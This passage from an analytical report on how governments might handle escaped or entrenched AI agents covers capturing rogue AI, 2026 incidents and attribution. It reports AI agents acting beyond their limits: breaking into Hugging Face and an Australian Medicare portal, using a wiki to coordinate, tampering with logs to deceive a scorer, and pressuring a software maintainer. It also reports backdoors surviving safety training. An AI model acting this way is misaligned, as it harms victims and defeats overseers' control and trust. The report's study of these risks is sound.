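| Expected gain if retaliation costs 20 | −1 | 2 |

If retaliation would do the state 10 units of harm, it does slightly better by using its own agents than by steering the AI. If the harm would be 20 units, using its own agents leaves the state worse off than if it did nothing, but it still benefits from steering the AI. A rival that threatened harsher retaliation could therefore push the state towards using the AI, which is the more dangerous weapon. The rival would do better to improve its chances of tracing the attack.

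Salehyan expects states to fight with their own forces when the stakes are high or they need quick results. By the same reasoning, a government would be unlikely to rely on an uncontrolled AI to open an invasion, since it couldn't be sure the AI would attack on the right day. Steering an AI against a rival seems better suited to a long campaign of harassment, where timing matters less.

### Capturing a copy

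A state that captured a copy of the AI would have some of the control that a sponsor lacks, but how much it captured would depend on where the model was running. Escaped agents may be programs that send requests to a model on the developer's computers. In that case, a seized machine would contain only the agents' tools and records, and the developer could cut off their access to the model. An entrenched AI would need its weights on machines it used, so a raid might capture the whole model.

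The captors could keep a captured AI on computers with no outside connection, test it thousands of times and delete any version that misbehaved. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report that players in a RAND exercise about rogue AI agents saw value in capturing versions of a model for analysis. A captured version could also serve as a weapon, and other governments would have trouble telling whether its captors meant to study it or attack with it.

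Retraining the copy to obey would be the hard part. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported in 2024 that its researchers had deliberately trained hidden behaviour into a model and that the behaviour survived further safety training. A captured AI might likewise pass its captors' tests and still keep its old aims. To attack a rival it would need a network connection, which it could also use to try to escape or rejoin the copies still at large. A cautious government could keep it offline, use it to search software for flaws, and have its own hackers carry out the attacks.

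Capturing an uncontrolled AI to use against rivals would be worth the risk only if it was much better than the models the government already had. A government with no advanced models of its own would have the most reason to try, but it might also lack engineers who could contain the AI.

### Agents under human direction

Hackers with suspected links to states already use AI agents that they direct themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude for espionage, and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to The Blaze's *Unprecedented AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting sophisticated cyberattack*. The attackers had to check the agents' work because the agents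 sometimes made things up.

In August 2026, the Israeli cybersecurity company Dream reported that a team of AI agents had broken into an Asian government's systems over four days in July. Dream didn't name the government, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan's. Blanchard and Satter (2026) report in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* that the attackers took personnel records from the justice ministry and scanned the nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. The attackers also targeted at least seven energy companies, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware.

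The attribution is weaker than in the Anthropic case, and the evidence doesn't establish that a government ordered the attack. Dream blamed no particular country or group, but it saw a "high probability" that the operators had a connection to China because their internal messages were in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. Taiwan's digital ministry said only that the attack came from overseas.

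Neither case involved an uncontrolled AI. Dream's researchers called the Taiwan operation autonomous from end to end, but they meant that the agents planned and carried out the intrusion. The ministry found that the hackers had combined manual work with AI agents. The security researcher Cris Thomas pointed out in The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* that somebody also had to choose whom to attack.

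The Taiwan attackers built their system from two free agent programs that anyone can download. If hackers can do this, most governments have little need to recruit an AI that might turn on them. The exceptions would be a government that desperately needed deniability, or one that encountered an AI far more capable than any it could download.

### Moving while a rival is busy

A state that exploits the disorder avoids the problem of control, because it doesn't have to deal with the AI at all. Japan similarly took advantage of Germany's defeat of France when, three months after that defeat, it moved troops into northern French Indochina in September 1940.

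Players in the RAND exercise feared this. Smith and colleagues report that the players asked for flexible ways to deter "opportunistic aggression" by China and other states while the United States dealt with a huge cyberattack. The players were American officials and analysts, so their request is much better evidence of what Washington would worry about than of what Beijing would do.

The same players also wanted China's help, so they would have been asking Beijing to help lock down networks while warning it not to move against its neighbours. Extra American ships near Taiwan might deter an invasion, but Chinese officials could take them as a sign that Washington was using the emergency as cover for a move of its own. A channel between the two governments could help if each used it to announce its deployments in advance and explain them.

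An opportunistic state would also have to consider its own vulnerability to the AI. An AI that had shut down American ports might also have compromised Chinese ports, which a Chinese army would need for supplies after crossing a strait. States would be most tempted to take advantage if the AI had hit one country hard and left its rivals alone.

Such a state might then turn to bloodletting. Without sending the AI weapons or money, it could put off searching its own data centres, or keep quiet about copies its spies had found, while the rival went on committing money and engineers to the hunt. From outside, this would look much like buck-passing or incompetence, so the state would run little risk of punishment. The main risk would be that the AI could use the extra months to grow. Truman's plan assumed that the United States could always help whichever side was losing. A state that let an AI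 wear down its rival might change sides too late for its help to be enough to stop the AI.

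## What have governments done when AI agents acted on their own?

In 2026 governments had to respond to AI agents that had done things nobody told them to do. These are the only real cases so far, and all involved escaped agents, the weakest form of autonomous AI. The three that drew the most attention were a break-in at Hugging Face in July, an intrusion into an Australian government health portal in June, and the use of a German programmers' wiki as a message board in May and June. OpenAI had built the agents in all three cases.

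There were many smaller cases. An executive at the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents between July and October. About half reached someone outside the company. He puts the real total at more than 80, but that is his own tally, and his company sells protection against such incidents.

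### Hugging Face

The agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

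The victim and the developer were both American companies, so no foreign government had much reason to get involved. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026).

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case appears to be the first in which an AI agent broke into a foreign government's system on its own. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent visited a public website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance, and broke in when the site blocked access to some of the information.

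The OpenAI agent that hacked Australia's Medicare web portal read unpublished statistics and parts of the site's program files, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records or kept any access. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". He also said the agent's visits to three other Australian sites looked entirely normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

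The delay caused at least as much anger as the intrusion. Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal (early on 19 June in Australia) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing old test and training runs |
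| Early September | Marles meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security centre |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
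| 22 September | OpenAI gives Australian officials a technical briefing |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach in New York |

About a week before OpenAI sent its email, Marles and Altman met to discuss working together. It is unclear whether Altman already knew about the breach when they met.

Albanese blamed OpenAI. He told Altman by phone of Australia's "extreme concern" and told reporters that the company had taken "way too long" to notify the government. He set up a taskforce, asked for advice on whether to involve the police, and sent in forensic investigators from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. Officials closed the portal and moved its data to a safer system, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*.

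On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, but did not publish the review's findings. It also promised a new AI safety regulator. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that the review was more cautious than some headlines suggested, recommending only that the government "consider" making AI companies report incidents within a set time. The government will also look at a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

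OpenAI will probably face no penalty. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent's actions broke no existing law. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry into AI that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 23 November, at a senator's request, a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of messages about the affair. In them, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

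In press accounts Albanese's complaints all go to OpenAI, and none mentions a protest to the US government. Australia may have raised the matter privately. But a protest would have been awkward, because American agencies were victims too. FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* lists the commerce department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, among the sites that agents had entered. (The Associated Press described the agents more cautiously as having "probed" US government sites.)

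### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. In May and June, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to it to share answers and advice with one another while they worked on test tasks. They overran a site that volunteers had maintained for 25 years, though they accessed nothing confidential. A moderator began deleting their pages in June. Two American researchers found the activity in late August while looking for signs of agents acting without permission.

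OpenAI officials had known for weeks without saying so publicly, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own only after the researchers published. It then announced rules for disclosing such incidents.

The European Commission received a report from OpenAI and opened an inquiry, according to LB.ua's *Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент* ("OpenAI agents seized a German wiki forum and hid the incident for weeks", 2026), a Ukrainian article based on Euronews reporting. The EU's AI law requires companies to report serious threats immediately. The coverage doesn't mention Germany's government.

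China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, published a warning about the wiki in September. It said that agents that find a meeting place can teach one another to get around restrictions, and that the danger grows when meeting places span borders and are hard to trace. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the ministry complained that the company had noticed the activity within weeks and failed to disclose it promptly. The ministry advised anyone whose agent oversteps its limits to stop the agent immediately and keep the records.

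The warning accused no government. This is a little surprising, because the ministry regularly warns the Chinese public about American spying, and here an American company's software had misbehaved on a foreign website. Similarly, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, attributes the Medicare breach to an OpenAI agent and quotes Marles, but doesn't mention the US government. Neither case involved a Chinese victim, however, and China also has companies whose agents might one day get into someone else's server.

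### Joint action

The closest governments came to a coalition was a statement on 21 September, in which more than 20 countries, including Australia and Singapore, backed a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of the most advanced AI models. Australian Prime Minister Albanese had known about the Medicare breach for about two days but had not yet made it public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* reports that his government used the breach to strengthen its case for joining the call.

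The signatories want countries to work together on global standards and to keep AI under human control. This falls far short of balancing, which would mean contributing something, such as investigators or access to data centres. In his own UN speech, President Trump attacked calls to slow down AI. Later that week, Washington announced its incident channel with Beijing, which has not yet proved effective in an actual incident.

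Governments also have no shared list of what has gone wrong. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects news reports of AI incidents, but Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that the collection misses much of what companies find in private testing.

The same article describes a case in which a government body was running the agents. In July the UK AI Security Institute set agents a hacking challenge, gave them internet access and switched off some safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs the agents took unauthorised actions in the real world. One tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm, published the episode on 4 August and later tightened its isolation of test systems. To learn how an AI would act outside human control, a government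 may have to accept some risk of losing control of it.

### What Washington calls a control incident

On 16 October three American agencies published ten practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence; and CISA, which helps to defend civilian networks. The document uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI because an executive order had directed federal agencies to do so.

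It defines an *SI control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits, whether those limits define its task or keep humans in charge. A *near miss* is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cyber incidents, in which a computer system is the target. The Medicare breach would count as both, but an unauthorised payment by an agent might be only a control incident.

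The agencies call an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If a foreign government planted text that led an agent to attack a rival's server, the attack would not count as a control incident. For a victim deciding whom to blame, this is the most important distinction, although an investigator would still have to find the planted text.

The definition also assumes that the agent has an operator. An entrenched AI that had left its developer would have nobody to set its limits or report on it.

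Under voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA, companies should be able to shut their agents down, preserve evidence, tell NIST and the NSA about incidents and near misses, and inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Legal duties to report ordinary cyberattacks still apply. The Mitiga executive objects that the guidance is written for companies like OpenAI, while the organisations their agents broke into were not training or testing such agents, though the guidance does recommend notifying those affected. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that in November NIST announced plans to revise its main guide to computer security incidents, and that it may add a section on AI that malfunctions or causes harm without an attacker.

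### Did any government take a side?

Governments held the agents' developer responsible and looked for ways to make it behave better, much as they might after a chemical leak. No government is known to have bargained with the agents, tried to recruit them, protected them or joined other governments in fighting them.

Albanese used more dramatic language. He said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer, if you like", and his government later called it "a rogue AI agent" in a press release. Officials may therefore find it easier to admit that a machine acted on its own than Wendt and Duvall's argument about flying saucers suggests. The agent had already finished and done little damage, which probably made the admission easier.

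Walt's theory fits this response, since the agents had little power of their own and the Medicare agent's aim was traceable to a question about health spending. But officials who simply thought the software was faulty would have done the same, so the incidents are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

Australia did have something to gain from OpenAI, though not from the agent. Albanese wants AI companies to invest in the country, and a central recommendation of the review was to engage with the leading developers. Schweller argues that states often bandwagon for this kind of gain. A government that hopes a company will build data centres has a reason to describe a break-in by that company's agent as minor, although this one was minor.

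An entrenched AI would present governments with problems that these agents could not. Australia lost only one old website by resisting the agents, whereas searching for an entrenched AI might disrupt its banks. The agents had no money or technology to offer a government that left them alone. The developer did most of the investigating, so governments had no expensive investigation to leave to one another. The record doesn't show what a government would do if the developer said it could no longer help.

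The victims were also mostly on good terms with the United States. Australia is an American ally and accepted OpenAI's explanation that its models had taken actions it did not intend. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked Channel 4 News what would happen if the next case were an American agent hacking a Chinese website, or the reverse. The Chinese government might well not accept such an explanation.

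The record is also biased because it contains only agents that somebody noticed, so it would omit an AI that had hidden well enough to become entrenched. And governments that can end a problem by telephoning the developer have learned almost nothing about facing a dominant AI, one stronger than themselves.

### Twelve weeks

The incidents are better evidence about how soon a government would find out. Eighty-four days passed between the agent's entry into the Medicare portal and OpenAI's email. OpenAI didn't know what had happened for up to eight of those twelve weeks, and it knew for the last four without telling Australia. The Australian government then took nine days to tell its prime minister.

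Nobody stopped the agent during this time because it had finished long before anyone noticed. An entrenched AI could have used those weeks to grow. If it had doubled its copies every two weeks, for example, it would have had 64 times as many by the time the email arrived.

Detection was much faster at Hugging Face than in Australia, where the security agencies had noticed nothing. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, and the developer identified its agents within about a week. Other delays were closer to Australia's. The Mitiga executive writes that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

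Governments could shorten some of these delays by law. Australia plans to specify how companies must notify it, and those that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. OpenAI knew about the breach for four weeks before reporting it, and a reporting deadline would have removed much of that delay. Only better monitoring could have shortened the eight weeks it took OpenAI to discover the breach.

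Australia also depended on a foreign company, OpenAI, to understand the breach. Its officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them, a week after the agency had confirmed the weakness.

The United States, as OpenAI's home state, can get such information more directly. Its courts and Congress can demand records and staff testimony from the company, and the October guidance calls for developers to send their reports to American agencies.

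The US government has made little use of this leverage. Its guidance is voluntary, and Trump has argued against slowing AI down even though agents reached US government websites. Smaller states have therefore had to deal with the developer themselves, as Albanese did by phone. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, wants Australia to require companies to follow its rules if they do business there, which would work as long as the developer valued Australian customers.

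All of this leverage depends on the developer still being able to control its agents. If an AI were paying for its own machines, pressuring the developer would achieve little, and the states hosting the AI would have the most power over it.

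## How could a victim tell an AI's own act from a state's attack?

In the incidents of 2026, the developer eventually told governments that its agents were responsible. A victim that was not told would have to work out whether a government had ordered the attack, and might have to respond before it knew. *Misattribution* means blaming a state for what an AI did on its own, or excusing a state's deliberate act as an AI's.

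### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith and colleagues at RAND put this problem to players in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. They ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players each time. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

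In the first turn, the players learn that a huge cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. By then the agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. Nobody knows what they want, and they don't communicate.

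The players' first-turn recommendations depended on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had done it, they thought the United States would need China's help very quickly to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They saw these responses as incompatible, because Washington could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing for close cooperation.

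They may have overstated this a little. A government could raise the alert level of its forces at home and still call Beijing. But a large deployment near Taiwan would be difficult to explain away, and harder to reverse once China had responded with its own.

Uncertainty about further attacks made the players favour more aggressive responses. In a real crisis, that uncertainty would probably be greatest in the first few days, when the government knew least about the culprit.

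The players also identified steps they would take whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attackers might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would give investigators more time. However, players in every session doubted that the government could manage a large-scale shutdown of such machines, many of which belong to private companies.

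In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. If the United States used such a weapon on a data centre abroad, the host state might see only an American attack and not realise that the AI was the target. In one session, players pointed out that the AI might have compromised the world's telecommunications, so even a call to Beijing might be unreliable.

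The exercise is limited evidence of what states would do. Everyone played an American official, so nobody had to decide, as Beijing would, whether to believe an American warning about a rogue AI. The AI never spoke or offered anyone a deal, and no state sheltered it. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the last session. The organisers also withheld the culprit's identity and asked the players to discuss it, so it's unsurprising that attribution seemed important to them, and the conflict between their responses is more informative.

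The second turn may be the least realistic part, because the culprit was confirmed after a week and a real government might never be that certain.

### How investigators identify an attacker

Governments identify many attackers. Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at this, although the work remains tedious. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) divide the work into three layers. On the technical layer, investigators establish how the attackers got in and what they did. On the operational layer, analysts combine these findings with other intelligence and develop competing explanations of the attack. On the strategic layer, which is largely political, senior officials judge who was responsible and why, and decide how to respond.

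Uncertainty usually grows from one layer to the next. An investigator may be able to use the files a program left behind to prove how it entered a network, but is unlikely to find a file that proves why a government wanted it there.

Attackers' working hours and language can offer clues to who they are. When the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, it noted that their programs checked for instructions during Shanghai business hours and paused at lunchtime. The security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang in a spying program called Careto, whose control servers were mostly in countries where people don't speak Spanish. Rid and Buchanan warn that attackers can easily fake both kinds of clue. Attackers can also make their code resemble another country's. The program that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features that made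 it look North Korean, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

Investigators often identify the government behind an attack with intelligence from outside the network. In the late 1990s, intruders stole files from the Pentagon and NASA in a campaign that American investigators called Moonlight Maze. The investigators used intercepted communications and human informants, and checked old aerial and satellite images for communications equipment recently added to suspected buildings. They concluded with reasonable certainty that the Russian government was responsible. Investigators can also identify one hacker and then the hacker's employer. In 2014 the security company CrowdStrike traced a hacker's online name to a man whose photo album showed a Chinese army building in Shanghai.

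### Why an AI's traces would lead to a state

An autonomous AI works for no one, but its traces would still lead investigators to particular countries. If they followed its connections, they would reach rented or hijacked machines in a host state. If they recovered a copy of the model, they could probably identify the developer, and so the home state. Neither finding would show that a government had ordered the attack.

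Ordinary hacking tools already make it hard to tell who is behind an attack. In November 2026 the FBI warned that hackers were using ARTEX, a Chinese-designed program that uses AI to look for weaknesses in networks (Phillips 2026, *National intelligence director*). The program is open source, so a victim that found it on its servers would know where the tool came from but not who had used it.

Some of the usual clues would become less useful. Activity without breaks wouldn't distinguish an autonomous AI from AI agents working for a spy agency. A model may write well in many languages, so the language of its notes would be weak evidence of whom it served.

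An attack's sophistication would also become weaker evidence that a state was responsible. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Rid and Buchanan point out that its makers needed detailed knowledge of those centrifuges and would have had to test the program on similar machines, which left very few suspects apart from governments. An entrenched AI might be able to write such a program without a government's help. It would have much more trouble acquiring centrifuges unnoticed, so signs of physical testing would still suggest a state.

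Intercepted messages between the people who ordered an attack can be among the best evidence against a government. If an AI acted alone, there would be no order to intercept. But an intelligence service that found no order couldn't be sure none existed.

Investigators might fill this gap with what they already believed. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to a few Shia activists in their own country. The investigators might assume that Iran, a Shia power and a rival, had directed the activists, even if the evidence didn't support it. American officials who found a Chinese company's model behind an attack could likewise assume that Beijing had directed it.

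The choice of target could also suggest that an AI had acted alone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, which would be of little use to a foreign intelligence service. Damage to the suspected state would be weaker evidence of its innocence, since Russia's NotPetya attack also spread to Russia's state oil company.

Any logs the developer kept could make an escaped agent's attack easier to attribute than a human hacker's, since hackers seldom leave such a complete record. But the developer would have to share the logs honestly, and faster than OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach. The logs would also not cover an entrenched AI's later actions, and a government that had secretly directed the AI would have good reason to withhold its own records.

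Investigators could also publish what they knew and watch what happened. Careto's operators dismantled their campaign within an hour of Kaspersky's report on it. A government can usually call off its own agents, so if an attack continued when the suspected state badly wanted it to stop, that would suggest nobody could stop it. However, Rid and Buchanan also describe a spying campaign called NetTraveler, whose operators moved their servers to Hong Kong after being exposed and carried on.

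### Eighteen days in November

American officials faced a milder version of this problem in November 2026. On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide for about four hours. Over the next four days, technical problems affected United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Marriott hotel chain and a classified network at the National Security Agency, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026). Many Americans suspected an attack, and some suspected AI agents.

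On the first night, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he had seen "zero evidence" of a cyberattack or AI involvement, but he ruled nothing out, according to The Signal's *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 5 hours* (2026). By Tuesday, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton was telling interviewers he was "fairly confident" that the failures were neither a cyberattack nor the work of a foreign state, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). The administration had an interest in calming people, but Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also said there was no indication of an attack.

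The FAA's head told Congress on 1 December that flights stopped because a technician had installed a new router on a faulty fibre-optic line in Arkansas, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). The contractor that runs the network says it gave the FAA full access to its logs, and Cisco, which makes some of the routers, wrote its own account of the failure, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.

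Officials therefore took four days to deny an attack with some confidence and eighteen to explain the flight stoppage publicly, although an FAA employee had helped locate the apparent source within hours. The equipment and witnesses were in the United States, and no attacker was hiding evidence, though the companies involved reportedly blamed one another. An investigation that depended on records in a rival country would probably take much longer. Rid and Buchanan warn that in serious cases political events may outpace the investigators.

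No attacker caused the November failures, which Clayton thought were a side effect of organisations updating their systems to fix weaknesses. He and Warner both said that AI was helping people find such weaknesses faster. A government that suspects an AI or a rival should therefore first check whether anyone attacked it.

### Punishing an accident and excusing an attack

In this section, an accident means a harmful AI action that no government ordered, even if the AI intended the harm. A victim can err by punishing a state for an accident or by accepting a state's claim that its deliberate attack was an accident.

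Governments have come close to both mistakes without any AI. In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, killing more than 260 men. A naval court attributed the explosion to a mine but did not say who had laid it. Many Americans blamed Spain, which ruled Cuba, and the two countries were at war by late April. In 1976 a study led by an American admiral concluded that a coal fire had probably set off the ship's ammunition, though historians still argue about the cause. The United States also had other reasons for the war, especially Spain's harsh campaign against Cuban rebels.

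The murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria in 1914 is a closer parallel to an attack by an AI. Rid and Buchanan recall that Austria had to work out whether the assassin, Gavrilo Princip, was an agent of the Serbian state. An Austrian official sent to examine the evidence reported on 13 July that nothing showed the Serbian government had directed or prepared the murder. Austria declared war on Serbia about two weeks later. Individual Serbian officers had helped to arm the assassins, so Serbia was partly responsible for an attack its government had not directed. The home state of an escaped AI could be in a similar position if one of its agencies had been careless with the system or had secretly helped it.

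The opposite mistake, blaming an AI for a state's attack, is easier to make when the state poses as somebody else. In April 2015 hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted messages supporting the Islamic State group. French investigators soon suspected Russian hackers, and in 2018 the British government blamed Russia's military intelligence service. A state that wanted to blame a rogue AI could point to real incidents like those of 2026, and each new escape would make the excuse more believable.

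If a victim punished a state for an AI's accidental escape, it might start a war with a country whose help it needed against the AI. Other governments would also learn that reporting an escape was dangerous, and might keep quiet about the next one. If the victim instead mistook a state's attack for an AI's own act, the attacker would be free to try again. The victim might even invite the attacker's engineers into its networks to help hunt for an AI that had nothing to do with the attack. Rid and Buchanan fear that states may stop worrying about getting caught if they suffer no consequences when others identify them.

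### What a denial is worth

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much different kinds of evidence should change a victim's mind. Suppose that after an attack the victim thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI acted alone and an 80% chance that a rival government ordered it. The rival denies giving any order. The victim thinks a government would issue a convincing denial 70% of the time if the AI had acted alone and 30% of the time if the government had ordered the attack.

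In a hypothetical 100 such cases, 20 are accidents and 80 are attacks. A convincing denial follows 14 of the accidents and 24 of the attacks. When the victim hears a convincing denial, there is therefore a 37% chance (14 in 38) that the case is an accident.

Suppose instead that the rival produces logs of what the AI did, and they pass a check by independent experts. The victim thinks a government could produce such logs 70% of the time after an accident, but only 5% of the time after an attack. They would then appear in 14 of the 20 accidents and 4 of the 80 attacks, so the chance of an accident rises to 14 in 18, or 78%.

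| What the victim learns | Accidents that fit, out of 20 | Attacks that fit, out of 80 | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| A convincing denial | 14 | 24 | 37% |
| Logs that pass an independent check | 14 | 4 | 78% |
| No logs that pass the check | 6 | 76 | 7% |
| Logs that an attacker could fake 40% of the time | 14 | 32 | 30% |

After an accident, a government is as likely to produce checked logs as it is to deny giving the order. The logs are much stronger evidence because an attacker could rarely produce them, whereas almost any government can issue a denial. A denial would add little to the logs, since any government that produced logs to clear itself would also deny giving the order.

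A guilty government may be able to fake unchecked logs almost as easily as it can issue a denial. In the table, logs that an attacker could fake 40% of the time are weaker evidence than the convincing denial. The AI might also have altered the logs. AND Magazine's *Part 2*, a commentary on the Hugging Face attack, reports that some of the agents tried to tamper with logs, apparently to deceive an automated scorer. An investigator would want copies held where neither the AI nor the suspected government could reach them, such as at a telephone company or a cloud provider in a third country.

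Asking for logs also creates a risk for an innocent government. It might be unable to provide them because the AI deleted them, or it might refuse to open a secret network to foreigners. In either case, the victim lowers its estimate of the chance of an accident from 20% to 7%.

A victim may accept evidence from a friendly state that would not clear a rival. If the victim starts out 95% sure the incident was an accident, a denial raises this to 98% and largely settles the matter. Australia's acceptance of OpenAI's explanation fits this pattern. If the victim starts out only 5% sure, the same denial raises this to 11% and checked logs raise it to 42%, so the victim would still think an attack more likely.

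Whether the victim should retaliate also depends on which mistake would be worse, punishing a rival for an AI's own act or excusing a real attack. If both were equally bad, the victim should retaliate when the chance of an attack was above 50%. If it initially put that chance at 80%, it would retaliate even after a convincing denial, which would lower the chance to 63%, but not after seeing verified logs, which would lower it to 22%. If wrongly punishing the rival would be three times as bad as excusing an attack, perhaps because the rival had nuclear weapons, the threshold would be 75%, and the denial would be enough to prevent retaliation. A nuclear power would then have more reason than most states to attack and blame an AI.

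## When does a state answer for an AI it hosts or built, and how could it show it gave no order?

A government may owe compensation even if it convinces the victim that it gave no order. International law holds states responsible for what their officials do, and sometimes for failing to stop harm that others cause from their territory. The second ground will usually matter more when nobody directs the AI.

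### Whose act was it?

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Courts treat most of these articles as customary law, even though they are not a treaty. Customary law binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. Under the articles, a state acts wrongfully if conduct legally counts as its own and breaks an obligation it owes to another state.

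The conduct of *state organs*, such as armies, ministries or police forces, counts as the state's own when they act in their official role, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. The same applies to a private body to which the law has *delegated authority*, such as a company that runs a prison, while it is using that authority. Other people's conduct counts if they act on the state's instructions or under its *direction or control*, or if the state later *adopts* the conduct as its own. When students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) did not regard the seizure as Iran's act, but it held that the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved it and decided to prolong it.

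Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group to answer for its acts. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held that the United States, which had armed, trained and paid the contra rebels, would answer for their crimes only if it had *effective control* of the operations in which they committed them. The court found no such control, though the United States did have to answer for its own acts, such as laying mines in Nicaraguan waters. In *Tadić* (1999), the appeals judges of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only *overall control*, which a state has if it finances and equips an armed group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. In 2007 the ICJ declined to use this looser test for state responsibility, so effective control remains the safer guide.

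Suppose a state gives an entrenched AI machines, money and a list of a rival's power companies, and the AI later blacks out the rival's capital. Under the effective control test, the state answers for the blackout only if it directed that particular operation. Under the overall control test, helping to choose the targets might be enough. But the *Tadić* judges reserved the overall control test for organised groups with a hierarchy. A hundred copies of an AI working to one plan might qualify, if a court accepted software as a group. Agents that merely share tips on a message board probably would not. A state that limits its involvement with an AI so that it can plausibly deny responsibility is therefore less likely to answer for what the AI does.

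### The duty to stop harm

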